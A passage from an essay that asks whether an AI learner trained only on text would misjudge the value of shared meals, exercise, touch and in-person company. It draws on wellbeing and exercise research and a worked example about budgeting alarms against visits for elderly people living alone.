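It would have more trouble predicting whether he would eat them. Recipes and reviews describe how a dish tastes to someone who is well, but this man's medicine may make everything taste of metal, or he may be full after three mouthfuls. If nobody writes that down, the plan could meet all his nutritional needs and he would still leave most of the food uneaten.

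Appetite also changes within a single meal. *Touch Satiety* suggests that people get their fill of food much sooner than of gentle stroking, which participants liked only slightly less after dozens of repetitions. A learner would therefore need to lower the value it assigns to more food much faster than to more stroking.

*Sharing meals is associated with greater wellbeing* (De Neve, Dugan and colleagues, 2026) provides good survey evidence on eating together, from more than 150,000 people in over 140 countries. The polling company Gallup asked them on how many of the last seven days they had eaten lunch with someone they knew, and asked the same about dinner. People who had shared one meal that week rated their lives at 5.2 out of 10 on average, compared with 4.9 for people who had shared none. That gap is about half the drop associated with unemployment, one of the largest effects in wellbeing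 research.

This comparison puts a shared meal and a job on the same scale, so it is better evidence than the touch trials of how much one good matters relative to another. But De Neve and colleagues stress that they can't tell whether sharing meals makes people happier or the reverse. Although the link remained after they controlled for income, household size, employment and other factors, cheerful people may get more invitations. If so, arranging a dinner for an unhappy man would help him less than the 0.3 points suggest. The survey also counts unpleasant shared meals, such as dinner with a bullying father.

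The conditions vary a good deal from place to place:

- An extra shared meal went with a larger gain for people living alone than for people living with others, though this did not hold in the United States.
- Sharing meals was strongly linked to how people rated their lives in North America, Australia and New Zealand, but only weakly in East Asia.
- According to *I bought it, but I still don’t know what it is*, a study of international students in Norway, eating alone was especially hard for some students from cultures where food is shared. It cites research in which Korean students felt worse about eating alone than Japanese students did.

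A learner trained mostly on American writing might wrongly assume that a student eating noodles by himself in Osaka is lonely. Older American writing could also mislead it about Americans today. In 2023, 26% of them had eaten all of the previous day's meals alone, up by more than half since 2003.

### Movement

Many trials test movement as a medical treatment. Cochrane's *Is exercise effective for treating depression?*, updated in 2026, covers 73 randomised trials with nearly 5,000 depressed adults. Compared with no treatment, exercise reduced their symptoms by 0.67 standard deviations on average. In the seven trials with the most careful methods, the reduction was 0.46, with a plausible range of 0.04 to 0.88. Exercise did about as well as psychological therapy and perhaps as well as antidepressants, though few trials followed people for long afterwards.

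Cochrane's *Exercise to treat depression yields similar results to therapy and antidepressants* reports that trials suggest greater improvements with 13 to 36 sessions of exercise, and that light to moderate exercise may help more than vigorous exercise.

A learner would need to be cautious with numbers like these. *Exercise interventions are most consistently supported for depressive disorders* describes another review, which combined exercise with yoga and tai chi and found an effect of 0.63. Correcting for missing studies reduced the effect to 0.11. But a model can learn about publication bias from text as well as anyone can, so this problem doesn't come from lacking a body.

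The larger risk is that the learner mistakes what the trials measured for the whole value of movement. A father who chases his daughter round the garden for 20 minutes gets moderate exercise, but he wouldn't trade it for 20 minutes on an exercise bike, because he was playing with her. A symptom score also can't explain why a healthy woman swims in a cold lake, or why a man of 60 who plays football badly still turns up every Thursday.

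Text probably covers the early stages of a skill better than what it is like to be good at it. A beginner learning to ski is told a lot about where to put his weight. Most of the pleasure comes later, when he no longer has to think about it, and by then he has less to write down.

How hard exercise feels matters even for medical advice. A brisk walk is light exercise for a nurse of 30 but may be hard for her grandmother. The grandmother can tell from her breathing and her legs, and can adjust her pace without working out why. A text-trained learner has to ask whether she can still talk comfortably while walking, and rely on her answer. Andrew Clegg, who led the Cochrane review, says that exercise doesn't work for everyone and that people need an approach they are willing and able to keep up. A woman may give up a sensible programme because she dreads the cold changing room.

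### Physical presence

Most research on presence compares meeting in person with talking through a device. In one project, college students completed more than 139,000 short surveys about how they felt and whom they had been with. Medical Xpress (2022) reports that they tended to feel best after seeing people in person or after a mix of in-person and virtual contact, and that purely virtual contact was still better than none.

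Other results are less consistent:

- In *Day-to-day Social Interactions Online and Offline*, people in a Spanish sample felt less good after digital contact than after meeting in person, but people in a Dutch sample did not.
- *Remote Communication and Loneliness During the COVID-19 Pandemic* studied people who had stopped seeing their friends in person. Those who kept in touch remotely were about 18% less likely to be lonely. Phone calls and text messages went with less loneliness, but video calls did not.
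- In a Stanford experiment described by the World Economic Forum, 72 people worked in pairs, half of them in person and half on Zoom. The pairs who met in person did better work and felt more cooperative. When participants spent two minutes expressing appreciation for each other, they felt closer whether or not they were in the same room.

BYU describes a review by its psychologist Dianne Tice, who argues that people who don't share a space miss things such as subtle facial signs, well-timed responses and unplanned moments. But the review also found that shy people in particular seem to feel better about interacting online, according to TerraDaily. A text-trained learner would therefore be wrong to recommend a party to everybody.

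The surveys can't fully separate the effect of a medium from the reasons people use it. A man who video-calls his mother in hospital may feel low afterwards because he is worried about her, not because they spoke by video. The date of the evidence matters too. Many people complained during the pandemic that video meetings were tiring, but PsyPost reports that a later study no longer found them more exhausting. A learner trained mainly on text from 2020 and 2021 would overestimate how much people mind video meetings.

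Text also overrepresents remote contact. Friends who message each other all evening leave a complete record of what passed between them, while friends who spend the evening together on a sofa, mostly in silence, might leave one line in a diary saying it was nice. A learner that judged the importance of a friendship by how much writing it produced would rank these two friendships in the wrong order.

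### How does a wrong weight do harm?

Suppose a learner has all of these facts right and has to help the city from the first section, which is planning care for old people who live alone. The city has 100 units of money for each person. It can spend x units on alarms and medical checks, which the written record describes well, and y units on visits. Let the true value to the person be

V = √x + √y

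Because of the square roots, each extra unit is worth less than the one before. That is reasonable for company, since an embrace or a shared meal seems to do more for people who have few of them. The best split is 50 and 50, worth 2 × √50, or about 14.1.

Now suppose the learner knows the shape of both curves but gives visits only a fraction w of their true weight. It maximises √x + w√y. At its chosen split, moving one more unit either way would gain nothing by its own reckoning:

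1 / (2√x) = w / (2√y), so y = w²x

Because the error in the weight is squared, a learner that gives visits a quarter of their correct weight spends only a sixteenth as much on them as on alarms.

| Weight given to visits | Alarms | Visits | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| Half | 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| A quarter | 94 | 6 | 12.1 |
| None | 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

The old man loses about 5% of the possible value if the weight is half what it should be, 14% if it is a quarter, and 29% if it is zero. So the learner can do a decent job without being very accurate.

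This is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on the formula. If the true value were x + y, every split would be worth 100 and a wrong weight would do no harm. If people need a minimum of y, a wrong weight can do far more damage. Suppose that a person with fewer than 20 units of visits becomes so isolated that nothing else makes up for it, and the plan's value falls to zero. The best split is still 50 and 50, and the learner that halves the weight of visits just reaches the minimum. The learner that gives visits a quarter of their weight chooses the same split as before, but its plan is now worth nothing.

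A required minimum can also protect people. If the city requires at least 20 units of visits in every plan, even a learner that ignores visits has to choose 80 and 20, which is worth 13.4. City officials can set such a rule without knowing exactly what a visit is worth, as long as they know roughly how little company is too little.

### Would a perfect substitute be a loss?

The city might also send a robot in place of the visitor. If the robot matched every written description of a good visit, a text-only learner would have no reason to prefer the human visitor, and would presumably choose whichever was cheaper.

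The robot might still feel wrong in a way nobody had thought to describe. Machines already come close to human touch for simple strokes on the arm. In *Modulation of the post-auricular reflex in response to social and CT-optimal touch*, people rated human touch only about 3% higher than robotic touch. Two participants in *Simulating the psychological and neural effects of affective touch with soft robotics* who disliked other people's touch preferred the robotic device. Robots do worse when touch is part of a conversation. *Speech-touch integration for affective human–robot interaction* found that only three of eleven systems used touch sensors, so most could not respond to how a person touched them back. When people try the robot and complain about problems like this, a learner can learn from the complaints.

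A harder case is a robot that feels exactly right. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked. A woman floating in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain would think and feel that she was making a friend or writing a great novel. Nozick thought people would have good reason not to plug in for life, because they want to actually do these things as well as experience doing them.

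The same reasoning applies to presence. Suppose a widower gets a video call every evening from a system that looks and sounds exactly like his daughter, and he enjoys the calls as much as he would enjoy hers. Although the calls lack nothing he can see or hear, he would probably feel a loss if he found out that she had never made them, because he wanted her to have thought of him.

Nozick's example isn't decisive. A woman who learned that she had already spent ten years in the machine might well want to stay with the friends she had made there, which suggests that people's reluctance to enter it comes partly from attachment to the life they know. The argument also applies to some bodily goods much more than others. A man with a sore back may not care whether a person or a chair massages it, and in the review by Packheiser and colleagues, touch from objects benefited physical health as much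 as touch from people.

If the widower's complaint is fair, the mistake has little to do with lacking a body. A planner that had felt many hugs could also make it if it scored visits only by how they felt. A text-only learner might even find the mistake easier to avoid, because people often put this preference into words, as when parents write that they want their son to come home this year instead of a present.

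### Hasn't enough been written already?

People constantly praise and complain about their bodies, and they often start writing about a good they had taken for granted when they lose it. *Face-to-face more important than digital communication for mental health during the pandemic* notes that in 2020 governments ordered or asked half of the world's population to stay at home. Many people discovered what they missed at the same time, while they were at their computers and could write about it. A learner's training text from those years probably contains more about the absence of hugs than people wrote in the decades before.

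That is a good reply to the claim that text leaves out touch altogether, but it covers only people who write. A newborn has never described being held, and a woman with advanced dementia may no longer be able to. Among people who do write, those who felt a loss most keenly may be over-represented, so the learner could overestimate how much hugs matter to a man who is happy on his own.

Models' valence ratings for words correlate with people's at above 0.90, so these models are unlikely to treat a friend's hug as a bad thing. But a learner can know that something is good and still give it the wrong weight. Every learner in the table above except the last treats visits as good, and one of them still loses 14% of the value. The evidence about weights is more reassuring. When GPT-5.4 chose between life stories without reasoning first, its weights were within 50% of people's, and an error of that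 size in the weight of visits would lose at most about 5% of the value in the example. Nobody has shown that its weights for touch or shared meals are as close.

### What if people choose for themselves?

A planner that lets people choose may not need an estimate of what a hug is worth. The city could give each old person the 100 units to spend as they choose. A woman who values visits and alarms equally would buy 50 of each, whatever the learner estimated, and her neighbour who can't stand visitors could spend everything on alarms. This handles differences between people better than any average could. It also avoids L. A. Paul's problem of valuing unfamiliar experiences, at least for people who have had plenty of visitors.

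Somebody still has to decide what is on offer, though. Suppose the learner gave visits a low weight when it planned the service, so the city hired few visitors and each unit of visits now costs four units of money. The woman can spend her 100 units however she likes, but her best choice, 80 units of alarms and 5 of visits, is worth only 11.2, less than the 12.1 she would have got from the learner's plan for her at the original prices. Her choice would also look like evidence that she cares little about company, and a learner trained on records of such choices could become more confident that visits deserve a low weight.

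Some goods also depend on what other people choose. De Neve and colleagues found that married Americans and parents eat with their households about as often as they did in 2003, but share fewer meals with people from outside. Unlike staying in, having the neighbours round for dinner depends on their agreeing to come. If all the residents of a building would like to eat together but have no dining room, giving each a voucher for a delivered meal won't produce a shared dinner.

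Some people can't choose at all. Someone else has to decide for a newborn, but the learner at least has trials to go on. In the review by Packheiser and colleagues, newborns benefited more from a parent's touch than from a stranger's, with effect sizes (g) of 0.69 and 0.39. A trial average would be much less useful for the woman with advanced dementia. A carer would have to put a hand on her shoulder, see whether she leaned towards it or pulled away, and write that down before the learner could take it into account.
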